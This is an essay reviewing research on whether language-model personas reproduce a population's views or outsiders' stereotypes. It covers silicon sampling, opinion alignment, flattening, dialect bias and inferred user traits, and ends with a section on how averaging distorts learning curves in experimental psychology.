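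Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes training text similarly. People with different beliefs and desires form intentions to communicate and then write, and a model of their text is "just a smoothed version" of the combined distribution. To test whether a network could learn the types of author from text alone, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types. A-authors believed one set of statements, B-authors believed another, and O-authors believed both, including the contradictions between them. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its author believed, without naming the author's type.

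Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author and 36% fitted only an O-author. An average author would have mixed the two sets in almost every article. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-authors, 89% of its output was A-type.

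Andreas describes a similar result from 2017 for natural text, which is messier than lists of statements. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found a single unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Holding that unit at an extreme value made the network generate favourable or unfavourable reviews. Larger models can still lose track of the speaker. In one of Andreas's samples from a GPT-3 model, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says she always made it for them.

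This account can explain persona prompts. A sentence such as "I am a retired farmer" is another clue that changes how much weight the model gives to different kinds of speaker. It helps to the extent that the training text includes enough writing by or about retired farmers for the model to have learned how they answer.

### Which language, and whose

Grindrod bases his view that a model describes a community's language on linguistic conventions, such as the English convention of putting the adjective before the noun. Conventions belong to groups, exist only if people follow them, and cover meaning as well as grammar. The best way to find them is therefore to examine a large record of many people's language, which is what a model learns from. Grindrod treats a model as a stand-in that linguists can study rather than as a theory of English. An underground map similarly stands in for a city's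 layout, even though its line colours correspond to nothing on the ground.

An obvious objection is that a model represents only the texts it learned from. Grindrod replies convincingly that a model which reproduced those texts perfectly would probably do badly on new ones, and that developers take steps to prevent this and test for it. He also points out that later rounds of training change the model, so it no longer purely reflects the original texts. This is true but does little to support the population view, because those changes need not make the model better represent the community that wrote the texts.

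Conventions are also easier to learn than proportions. A model could learn every convention for expressing an opinion on taxes and still be wrong about how many people hold that opinion.

In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) are more specific about what a model represents. They define a *variety* of language as a population of texts, distinguished by who produced them (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period). Scottish novels by twentieth-century women are a variety, and so is English as a whole. Any collection of texts is a sample from some variety, whether or not its compilers had one in mind. A few emails and conversations recorded in Britain represent British English, though badly. Grieve and colleagues trace many of the problems with language models to a mismatch between the variety developers intend to represent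 and the one they collected.

In this definition, the population consists of texts, not people. Register matters for surveys because answering an interviewer is an unusual situation. People who post about a tax rise have usually chosen to, whereas a pollster also gets answers from people who have never thought about it. A model could predict posts about taxes perfectly and still predict too few lukewarm survey answers.

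As a remedy, Grieve and colleagues propose collecting training text so that each dialect and register has its proper share. They admit that a model trained on this text would still produce some racist text, because some English text is racist. In that case, they suggest giving more weight to the varieties whose outlook a society wants to encourage. Doing so would deliberately shift the model from predicting the population towards predicting an idealised speaker.

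### People who write more count for more

In the mixture formula, P(t) is a type's share of the text, which can differ greatly from its share of the people. If one resident in ten of a town writes ten comments about a car ban and everyone else writes one, the frequent commenters produce 53% of the comments. If 80% of them favour the ban and only 40% of the others do, support is 44% among residents and 61% among comments. A model that learned the comments perfectly would predict majority support, although most residents don't favour the ban. If a developer then removes abusive comments, the shares change again, because the angrier side loses more of its text.

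*Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined whose word choices models match. The researchers used answers from 307 people who had filled in the last word of sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___." Half the people wrote "cry". The top model answers given for comparison were "run" (12%) and "bark" (8%). The researchers divided the people into 16 groups by age, sex, education and race, and checked how often the top-ranked word from each of 17 models was common in each group. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups ranged from 3.6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. Young non-white men tended to be matched worst.

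The largest version of GPT-2 had the smallest gap. But only the four GPT-2 models predict text from left to right, and the 47 non-white participants were split into groups, several with only two to four members. Part of the pattern could also arise without any fault in the models. Even a perfect model of all 307 people would have matched some groups better than others, because the groups differed in how often their members gave the most common word overall, from 58% of the time in one group to 75% in another.

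Opinions allow a more direct comparison with the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, without personas. They took the token probabilities of the answers and compared them with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Their measure takes account of the order of the options, which total variation distance ignores. Moving one person's answer from 5 to 4 costs 1, and moving it from 5 to 1 costs 4. If W is the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into the other, and N is the number of options, the score is

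1 − W / (N − 1)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Base models matched people with low incomes and moderate views best. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthier people, a profile similar to that of the workers whose ratings OpenAI had described using for an earlier model. No model did well on people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers. Three of OpenAI's models show the shift:

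| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The differences between groups are small compared with those between models. Oddly, ada matches every group better than davinci, a much larger model, possibly because the measure gives high scores to models that spread their answers evenly. In the city survey, a model that gave each of the five answers 20% on every question would score 0.90, compared with 0.60 for an average speaker and 0.50 for an idealised one. When Santurkar and colleagues prompted the models to answer as members of particular groups, most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but ada's did not. Its high scores may therefore reflect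 evenly spread answers more than accurate predictions of public opinion. The apparent match between base models and poorer Americans is somewhat suspect for the same reason.

Models can also invent the population themselves. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person behind each. The invented people were mostly young, white and Western. GPT-4o described 99% of them as white, 85% as agnostic and only about 0.1% as conservative. From the same answers, GPT-4o made 26% of the people women and GPT-3.5 made 91% women, so the two models can hardly both have represented the population accurately.

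The invented people may be young partly because GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires earlier while imitating a group of students with an average age of about 19. That doesn't explain why almost none of them were conservative. The training text can't be the only cause either, since the GPT models had also been through post-training. Another result fits the population view poorly, however one weights the text. When Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that involves hostility and disregard for convention, the share of GPT-4o's invented people who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%.

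### Correcting the weights

If the main problem is that the wrong people wrote the text, a researcher can supply the right ones. This is the reasoning behind silicon sampling, which Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced with GPT-3. For a vote V and a personal background B,

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

GPT-3's distribution of backgrounds, P(B), reflects who writes on the internet. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with backgrounds from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and used the model only for P(V | B), the distribution of votes given a background. They call a model's accuracy on P(V | B) its "algorithmic fidelity". Their central assumption is that a model contains many distributions, which suitable prompts can select. They don't claim that it can simulate a particular individual.

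The correction works only if the people who wrote the text resemble others who share their background. If widows over 75 who post about politics hold stronger views than those who don't, giving the group its proper share of the sample still counts the views of those who post as the views of the whole group.

In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as people with various backgrounds had done in an earlier survey. Argyle and colleagues showed the lists to 2,873 people, who judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. But because people judged the lists one at a time, the test did not measure whether the model would have the right share of Republicans call Democrats "socialist". A model that gave the same believable list every time would pass. Later benchmarks such as SimBench compare whole distributions of answers.

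### Predicting the results of experiments

Models have done best at predicting how a group's answers change when researchers change what its members read. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects. They had GPT-4 answer as members of such samples and compared the answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation cannot explain the match.

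A later version of this work appeared in *Nature*. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones. This is consistent with the high correlation, since predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points would correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3. According to Bickley, combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones produced the most accurate forecasts.

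Such results support the population view less than they seem to. A model can lean towards approved answers by a constant amount, or vary its answers too little between people, and still predict the difference between two conditions. If a leaflet on air pollution raised the city's mean answer from 3.0 to 3.4, a model could predict that change exactly while giving every resident the same answer within each condition.

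Training on human text is not enough to make a model good at predicting how people will respond. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the effects in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's.

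Models predict less accurately when the question is about particular kinds of people or circumstances. *Simulating Public Opinion* cites a test in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments but did worse with studies on gender or outside the West. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a leaflet persuades cyclists but not drivers.

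The foreign-policy experiments of November 2026 show this limit most clearly. Simulated participants had reproduced the direction of most human effects, and Zhu and colleagues then tested whether they also reproduced who responded most, using 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic. Human and simulated results agreed in 91 combinations (84%), but in all of these neither showed a clear difference between people. Six differences appeared only among humans and eleven only in the simulation. A program that always predicted "no difference" would have matched the human results in 102 combinations.

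At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five apparent differences in 108 tests. The human data may therefore have contained almost no real differences for the simulation to detect, so the experiment cannot show that models are unable to detect them. It does show that the eleven simulated differences would have misled a researcher who believed them.

The amount of disagreement also depended on the task. When groups with a leader chose how to respond to an epidemic, simulated members disagreed slightly more than human ones, with a variance of 0.178 against 0.142. On the other two tasks, their answers varied less than people's.

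Zhu and colleagues finally tested whether simulated answers could improve an estimate from a small human sample. The method starts with the effect in the full simulation and corrects it by the error observed where human answers are available:

corrected effect = simulated effect (everyone) + [human effect (sample) − simulated effect (sample)]

With a quarter of the human answers, this method had an average error of 0.100, compared with 0.086 for the human answers alone. Giving the simulation a smaller weight, typically 11 or 12%, brought the error down to 0.085, which is hardly better than using the human answers alone. The full correction usually failed to reduce the error when the human sample contained too many people of one kind, even though the simulation might be expected to help more there by filling in the missing people. Across 120,000 such samples, the correction moved the estimate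 in the right direction 54% of the time but reduced the error only 41% of the time, because it often overshot.

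## The view that models predict stereotypes

The argument for the stereotype view is that text rarely records who wrote it. Much of what a model can connect with the words "retired farmer" is therefore what people have written about retired farmers, and many of those people have never farmed. The population view instead holds that a persona prompt works because the model has learned from text by people who fit the description.

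### Writing about a group and writing from inside it

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make this argument in detail in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. A woman who posts about her mortgage has no reason to mention her sex, so a model learns little from the post about how women in particular write about mortgages. When a passage does contain a phrase such as "the Asian person", an outsider is at least as likely to have written it as a member of the group. A model prompted with the same phrase therefore tends to produce an *out-group imitation*, an outsider's idea of what a member would say.

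The researchers tested the argument with 3,200 participants and 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others as they imagined a member would. The researchers also prompted four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small models from the Llama family) to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America. Each model gave 100 free-text answers per identity and question. Before comparing the answers, the researchers deleted words that named the identity, because the label alone could have made some answers look alike.

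They compared the answers in six ways. One method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each of the model's answers, it then finds the most similar answer by an insider and by an outsider, and tests which is closer on average. Six methods and four models give 24 comparisons per identity for the question of what it is like to be such a person in American society. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

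Wang and colleagues suggest that White people head this list because White Americans seldom mention their own race, which they regard as the norm, so mentions of it come largely from others. Outsiders also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. On political questions, which allowed 48 comparisons per identity, the count was only 15 for White people, but 32 for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision. Answering as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might perceive immigration differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, a reason that a sighted person might well expect a blind voter to give.

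The result is narrower than these counts suggest. The 24 comparisons measure the same answers in several ways, so they are not independent, and Wang and colleagues report a majority across the four models for only three of the 16 identities. They found no effect on annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers. The cause is also uncertain. An outsider imitating a blind person and a model given a one-line prompt both have only blindness to work with. Either might therefore rely on that trait, even if the model had learned from plenty of text by blind people.

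### Groups whose members are all alike

Wang and colleagues also found *flattening*: the models' answers for a group varied less than those of its real members. This held for all four models and nearly every identity and measure. Across 100 answers on a five-point scale, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the points. Asked about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly wrote about people ignoring one's pronouns, and usually gave these as "they" and "them". Among the real participants, one used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions about who counts as non-binary. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made GPT-4's wording as varied as people's, but only because much of it was nonsense.

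Wang and colleagues blame the training loss, which they say rewards a model for producing the likelier answer. This is mistaken, or at least incomplete, for a base model, because log loss also penalises a model for giving rare answers too little probability. All four models had also had some form of post-training, which is a more plausible cause.

Their third concern is *essentialising*, or treating membership of a group as a fixed essence that makes its members alike. A persona prompt that gives only a label encourages this, since the label is all that distinguishes one simulated person from another. GPT-4 opened replies with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man. Some designers use such personas only to collect varied ideas, for instance about the possible harms of a new app. Wang and colleagues found that, for this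 purpose, personas with random biographical details, personality types or even star signs produced at least as many different answers as personas based on race or gender.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*. They divided 2,000 World Values Survey respondents into three groups by socioeconomic status and had a small Llama model answer as each respondent. They then computed a silhouette score, which measures how much closer a person's answers are to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The simulated respondents scored 0.19 and the real ones −0.02, so status was some guide to a simulated person's overall pattern of answers but almost no guide to a real person's.

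In a second test, on 100 members of a British panel, telling models to avoid stereotypes left the variety within groups further from the human level than a plain profile did in two of three models. Adding events from each person's recorded life brought it closer in all three. But randomly chosen events produced between a third and a half of the best method's improvement, so part of the added variety came from giving a persona any details at all.

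### Names instead of labels

Authors' names often accompany their text, so a name might evoke what insiders write even if a label evokes what outsiders write. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. For Black men and women, this usually brought the models' answers closer to those of insiders, except when Llama-2 answered as Black men, but some difference remained. Names made less difference for White men and women.

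Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested names on five newer open models, with personas covering 15 combinations of gender with race or ethnicity. They introduced each persona by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), by a label ("a Hispanic woman") or by a list of categories and values, as on a form. They also varied the framing by telling the model to be this person, telling it to think of this person, or starting the prompt with an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about race and gender.

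The study measured stereotyping by counting *marked words*, which occur significantly more often in one group's self-descriptions than in those of White or male personas. These included "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas, "faith" for Middle Eastern ones, and "gender" and "identity" for non-binary ones. Using names instead of labels reduced the number of marked words in all five models, and so did the interview format. When an English prompt said to think of a Hispanic person, about 99% of the self-descriptions from OLMo-2-32B were not in English, but all of them were in English when the prompt used surnames instead.

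Using fewer marked words is an improvement only if real people rarely describe themselves with such words. Lutz and colleagues cite research indicating that they rarely do, but did not compare the models' self-descriptions with human ones. They did compare survey answers, and names did not help their best model, OLMo-2-7B. The average distance between its answers and those of real groups was 0.14 both with names and with labels in a direct instruction, but 0.12 with labels in an interview.

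Names may reduce stereotyping partly because they influence models less than labels do. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, added names, labels and other clues to requests for advice. Swapping typically Black names for typically White ones changed the responses very little, while swapping labels changed them more. A model might therefore stereotype a persona called Darnell Pierre less because it takes less account of his race, but his answers would then also lose the ways the group really differs from others. This can't be the whole explanation if names also bring the answers closer to those of the group's own members, as Wang and colleagues found.

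Names are also unreliable. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) points out that people don't always perceive a name as the researcher intended, and that its associations change between countries and over time. For example, when Lutz and colleagues used a surname that is typically Black in the United States, one model portrayed its bearer as "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a history enthusiast from Paris.

### Stereotypes in newer models

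A stereotype can be flattering. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three models from 2024 or earlier write social media posts as disabled people, including people with autism, blindness or depression, and compared them with Reddit posts by disabled people. The Reddit posts often described serious difficulties, sometimes in language suggestive of depression. The models tended to leave the difficulties out or soften them into something uplifting. The paper connects this with "inspiration porn", a critical term for stories that present disabled people mainly to encourage others. The models also gave more prominence to careers and entertainment when they wrote without mentioning a disability.

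These posts are idealised in the normative sense. They are also stereotyped, because they portray disabled people in general with the same brave cheerfulness. The two views are therefore compatible for some groups. But the comparison with Reddit posts may overstate the difference, because people who are struggling have more reason to write to strangers there.

Persona prompts can also have less effect than a user expects. *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025) relied on a finding from psychology that people use more abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype. Someone might write that one German "is punctual" but that another "missed the 8:15 on Tuesday". Six open models wrote short texts, either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 11 personas, such as a Baby Boomer or a socialist. The people they wrote about included a German who is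 always on time, one who is not, and one who loves fried chicken.

The texts were about equally abstract whichever German they described and whichever persona the model was given. On a scale from 1 to 5, their concreteness averaged about 3.1 for the Llama models and 2.9 for Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 3.35 for posts in which people described stereotypes that fitted themselves. Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the generated texts convey stereotypes. Their measure does not fully support this, because the generated texts lacked the contrast that reveals stereotyping in human writing. A safer conclusion is that the personas changed the wording but the texts remained generic.

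The newest models still produce groups whose members are too alike. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put eight policy questions to GPT-6-sol and five other models as 640 Korean personas, and compared the answers with two national surveys. Each persona had a written life story as well as a sex, age, education and region. Even so, two GPT-6-sol personas who shared those four traits chose the same pair of options on the original questionnaire 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents who shared them.

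The life stories did little to improve accuracy. When the prompt mentioned only "a Korean citizen", predictions differed from the survey results by 39 percentage points on average. Adding the four traits reduced the difference to 30 points, and adding the story as well brought it to 31.

The traits that the personas shared were often wrong. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the least likely age group to prefer stronger penalties for environmental harm to voluntary efforts, at 32%. Among real Koreans of that age, 53% preferred penalties, slightly more than among people in their twenties. Some of the smaller survey differences may have been sampling error, but the personas did no better on the 39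 differences above five percentage points, matching 14 and reversing 19. Running the model at temperature 1 instead of 0 did not improve the match.

A familiar kind of stereotype exaggerates a real difference. GPT-6-sol's predictions about older Koreans are closer to a stereotype that is false. Whether models also exaggerate the differences between groups is a separate question, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that they usually do for attitudes connected with identity.

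### Judging a speaker by dialect

All these prompts specify which group the model should imitate. A model can also infer a group from the way someone writes, and then predict things about the writer that nobody mentioned. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted the *matched guise* technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

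Their version, *matched guise probing*, gives a model a sentence in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the same content in Standard American English. The prompt might read "a person who says" the sentence "tends to be", and the researchers note how probable the model considers adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. A trait's association with African American English is then the average, over all pairs of texts, of

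log₂ [P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the first version and 0.2% after the second, that pair contributes log₂ 2, or 1, though the base of the logarithm only sets the unit. A trait equally probable after both versions contributes 0. Since the prompt never mentions race and the content is the same, the dialect must cause the difference. The researchers also used unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but differ in topic, and got similar results.

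Three older families of models, including GPT-2, associated African American English most strongly with adjectives such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the five words American participants most often chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. The strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all negative for the dialect but all positive when a prompt named African Americans openly.

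The models also predicted worse outcomes for speakers of African American English. They matched these speakers with jobs such as cook and guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor and psychologist. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. A defendant's grammar has no bearing on guilt, so the conviction rates should have been the same. But no court decides cases this way, so these figures don't show how large the bias would be in practice.

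Hofmann and colleagues call the models' hidden stereotypes more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. But the people were asked about a named group, while the models were given samples of a dialect. People, too, may be harsher when nobody mentions race. In one experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners thought a speaker giving an alibi was more criminal and less trustworthy if the speaker used African American English. The prompt is also about how someone would describe the speaker, so, as with text written by outsiders, a model could predict the descriptions accurately and still be wrong about the person.

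Neither size nor human feedback removed the hidden stereotypes in these models. Larger models understood the dialect better and expressed fewer open stereotypes, but their hidden ones were stronger. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, described African Americans more favourably than GPT-3, which was not, but the two models' associations with the dialect did not differ significantly. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove open racism because they know to look for it, while the usual feedback data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

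Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test on three later models, which rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, the bias was mostly small to moderate. It was largest for traits such as articulateness, which people often confuse with writing standard English, and close to zero for determination. The bias grew when the models saw both versions together, as a recruiter comparing applicants would. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half.

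Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons for two of the models. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that open stereotypes are milder. But their prompts named a dialect, whereas those of Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, and developers may have trained models to be careful only when the group is named. Kondapally and colleagues also trained a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, which reduced the bias on about half of the traits and increased it on others.

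### What a model assumes about its user

Users also give clues about themselves other than dialect. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked three small open models about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mentioned things that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup or beer, and others mentioned neutral things such as bread or water. To find out what the models had inferred, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's traits from a model's internal numbers.

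The probe classified 98.8% of users talking to Google's Gemma as Asian after six questions with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after neutral questions. For Llama the figures were 24.6% and 0%. If the user then asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when a user asked for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

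Models sometimes made such guesses even when users had stated the trait. When men mentioned stereotypically female interests, or women mentioned stereotypically male ones, the probe sometimes indicated that a model had assigned them the wrong gender, in up to 38.6% of cases for Llama. Gemma also mentioned the wrong gender more often in its answers to indirect questions. These answers are better evidence than the probe's results, because the probe tended to classify Llama's and Gemma's users as children after neutral conversations.

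The researchers could largely correct a wrong guess by pushing the model's internal numbers towards the trait the user had stated. When the user had stated nothing, pushing them towards "no information" tended to make the stereotyped group appear in even more of the answers to indirect questions.

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), users revealed something about themselves and asked for computer programs. The final responses mentioned the user's nationality 21.6 percentage points less often than the reasoning before them did. Someone reading only the response would therefore often miss that the model had noticed the user's nationality, although noticing a trait doesn't necessarily change the program.

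Advice from a frontier model still varies with such clues, though not in a consistent direction. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and the law, written so that the right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. The clues were a name, a label, African American English, and earlier conversations by real users from each group. For each prompt, they measured how much a clue changed the response compared with the one the model gave without any clue.

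The kind of clue affected the models' responses more than the race it indicated. Averaged over the models, the changes in response for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the kind of clue was the same. For users of the same race with different kinds of clue, the correlation was 0.66. The format may explain some of this, because every name appeared in the same kind of note about the user, and the note itself could change the response. But the clues also led to different conclusions about bias. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some clues and White users with others.

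This fits poorly with the simplest form of the stereotype view, in which a model identifies the user's group and then applies a fixed set of beliefs about it. It also means a company could test its hiring software by changing only the applicants' names and find no bias, even if the software marks people down for their dialect.

### Speaking for others

Hofmann and colleagues distinguish the harm of portraying a group badly from the harm of giving its members less, such as fewer job offers. The second kind can occur whenever a program reads what people have written and helps decide what happens to them, even if no one is using it to simulate a person.

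Wang and colleagues worry that simulated respondents could continue a history of speaking for people instead of asking them. For example, researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted volunteers. Relatives and carers of autistic people have campaigned for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. A model adds to this history when it answers as an outsider to the group would. Wang and colleagues consider the problem most serious when a question is about an experience that only members of the group have, and least serious for annotation.

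They think part of the objection would remain even if models became accurate, because the researcher would still be leaving people out. Polls also leave out nearly everyone, since a thousand respondents stand in for millions, but those respondents belong to the public they represent and can surprise the pollster with something nobody has written down.

Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be defensible as a supplement to human participants, for example in a pilot study, or where the material would distress people or the cost would be prohibitive. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) also counts designing pilot studies as a legitimate use, but warns against presenting a model's guess about a group as the group's own view.

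Jang, Min and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments. In their debates, participants nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. But participants ended up with nearly the same positions even when they could not see what the others had written, so the debates did not show how a public would change its mind.

This defence works best when the answers don't have to represent anybody. A city that wants to know what objections a car ban might meet can judge each simulated objection on its merits. But because personas based on star signs produce as much variety, the city hardly needs personas with a race or gender. Researchers running a pilot study who need a group's actual opinions have a better reason to use race or gender labels, but they also have to recruit some members of the group to check whether the simulated answers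 resemble theirs.

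## What averaging does to data in experimental psychology

Researchers who compare simulated answers with real ones usually start with the averages. But two groups can have the same average even if everyone in one group behaves alike and the people in the other behave very differently from one another. Experimental psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone simulated a survey, mostly in debates about how people and animals learn.

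### Ten learners

Suppose ten people have to discover a rule, such as "press the left key for striped shapes". Each scores 0 on every trial until they discover the rule, and 1 from then on. The first person discovers it on trial 1, the second on trial 2, and so on. On trial 4, four people score 1 and six score 0, so the mean is 0.4. The mean rises by 0.1 a trial until it reaches 1, which looks like steady improvement, although each person's score jumped from 0 to 1 as soon as they discovered the rule.

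Gradual learners could produce nearly the same line. If each had a 40% chance of being right on trial 4, a 50% chance on trial 5 and so on, about as many people would be right on each trial, and the answers on any one trial would vary about as much. But someone who jumped and was right on trial 5 is certain to be right on trial 6, whereas a gradual learner who was right on trial 5 has only a 60% chance. Researchers can see this difference only if they track each person's answers across trials, and averaging discards that information.

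The psychologist Krechevsky was already insisting in the 1930s on studying "the actual individual as an individual". *Slow or sudden* quotes his remark from the debate over whether animals learn by trial and error or by testing hypotheses. Most researchers continued to average their data. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* criticises learning curves that one of its authors helped to produce for people, macaques and pigeons. When people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the mean for each block of trials probably combines scores from people who have the rule with scores from people who don't.

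In 1953, Hayes proposed a remedy called the *backward learning curve*. The researcher lines up everyone's records at the trial where they mastered the task and averages backwards from there. For the ten learners, this gives a row of zeros followed by a row of ones. But the method can also make gradual learners seem to jump, because if mastery is defined as having made the last error, every later answer is correct by definition.

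The answers before the last error are more informative. *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models* (Suppes and Ginsberg, 1963) used them to test whether children learn concepts all at once. A child who is only guessing between two answers should be right about half the time throughout that stretch, whereas a gradual learner should improve.

### Which curves survive averaging

Sidman warned in 1952 that a group's average curve need not have the same form as its members' curves, and Estes worked out in 1956 which forms averaging preserves. If each person's scores follow a straight line, aᵢ + bᵢt for person i on trial t, the group's mean is also a straight line, with the average starting point and slope. The mean of exponential curves is also exponential if people differ only in where they start, but not if they also differ in how fast they learn.

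Estes wanted psychologists to keep using group curves. A theory about individuals implies that the mean curve will have a certain shape, so a mean curve with a different shape counts against the theory. But psychologists can't infer the shapes of individual curves from the mean curve, because an endless variety of individual curves can produce the same mean.

The longest dispute of this kind concerned the *power law of practice*. People get faster at a task as they practise it, with large gains at first and small ones later. Under the power law, the time they could still save is proportional to N^(−β), where N is the trial number and β is a positive constant. Under the rival exponential law, this time shrinks by the same proportion on every trial, whereas under the power law that proportion falls with practice. A theory of learning therefore has to explain different things depending on which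 law is right.

Averaging can turn one law into the other. Let a person's remaining time on trial N be e^(−c(N−1)), where c is that person's rate of learning, and suppose that the rates are spread over people with density e^(−c), so that many people are slow and a few are very fast. The group's mean is then

∫₀^∞ e^(−c(N−1)) e^(−c) dc = ∫₀^∞ e^(−cN) dc = 1/N

This is exactly a power law, with β = 1, although everyone in the group follows an exponential. The mean halves by trial 2, again by trial 4 and again by trial 8, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. For any one individual, every halving takes the same number of trials. The mean falls more and more slowly because the fast learners soon have almost no improvement left to make, and the remaining improvement comes from the slow ones.

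In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort compared the two laws on individual records and found that the exponential fitted better. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, used the argument above to reconcile this with the older results. They also cite simulations by R. B. Anderson in which averaging several kinds of individual curve, not only exponentials, tended to produce something like a power law. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends the mathematics to other cases.

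The exponential law has also needed revision. *Refining the Law of Practice* compares several laws, taking into account that some are flexible enough to fit almost anything. In a clear majority of the tasks it examines, the best law is a delayed exponential. Many people's records are also not smooth. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks in which the averages followed the power law well, but a smooth curve best described only 14 to 22% of the participants. The others improved partly in steps.

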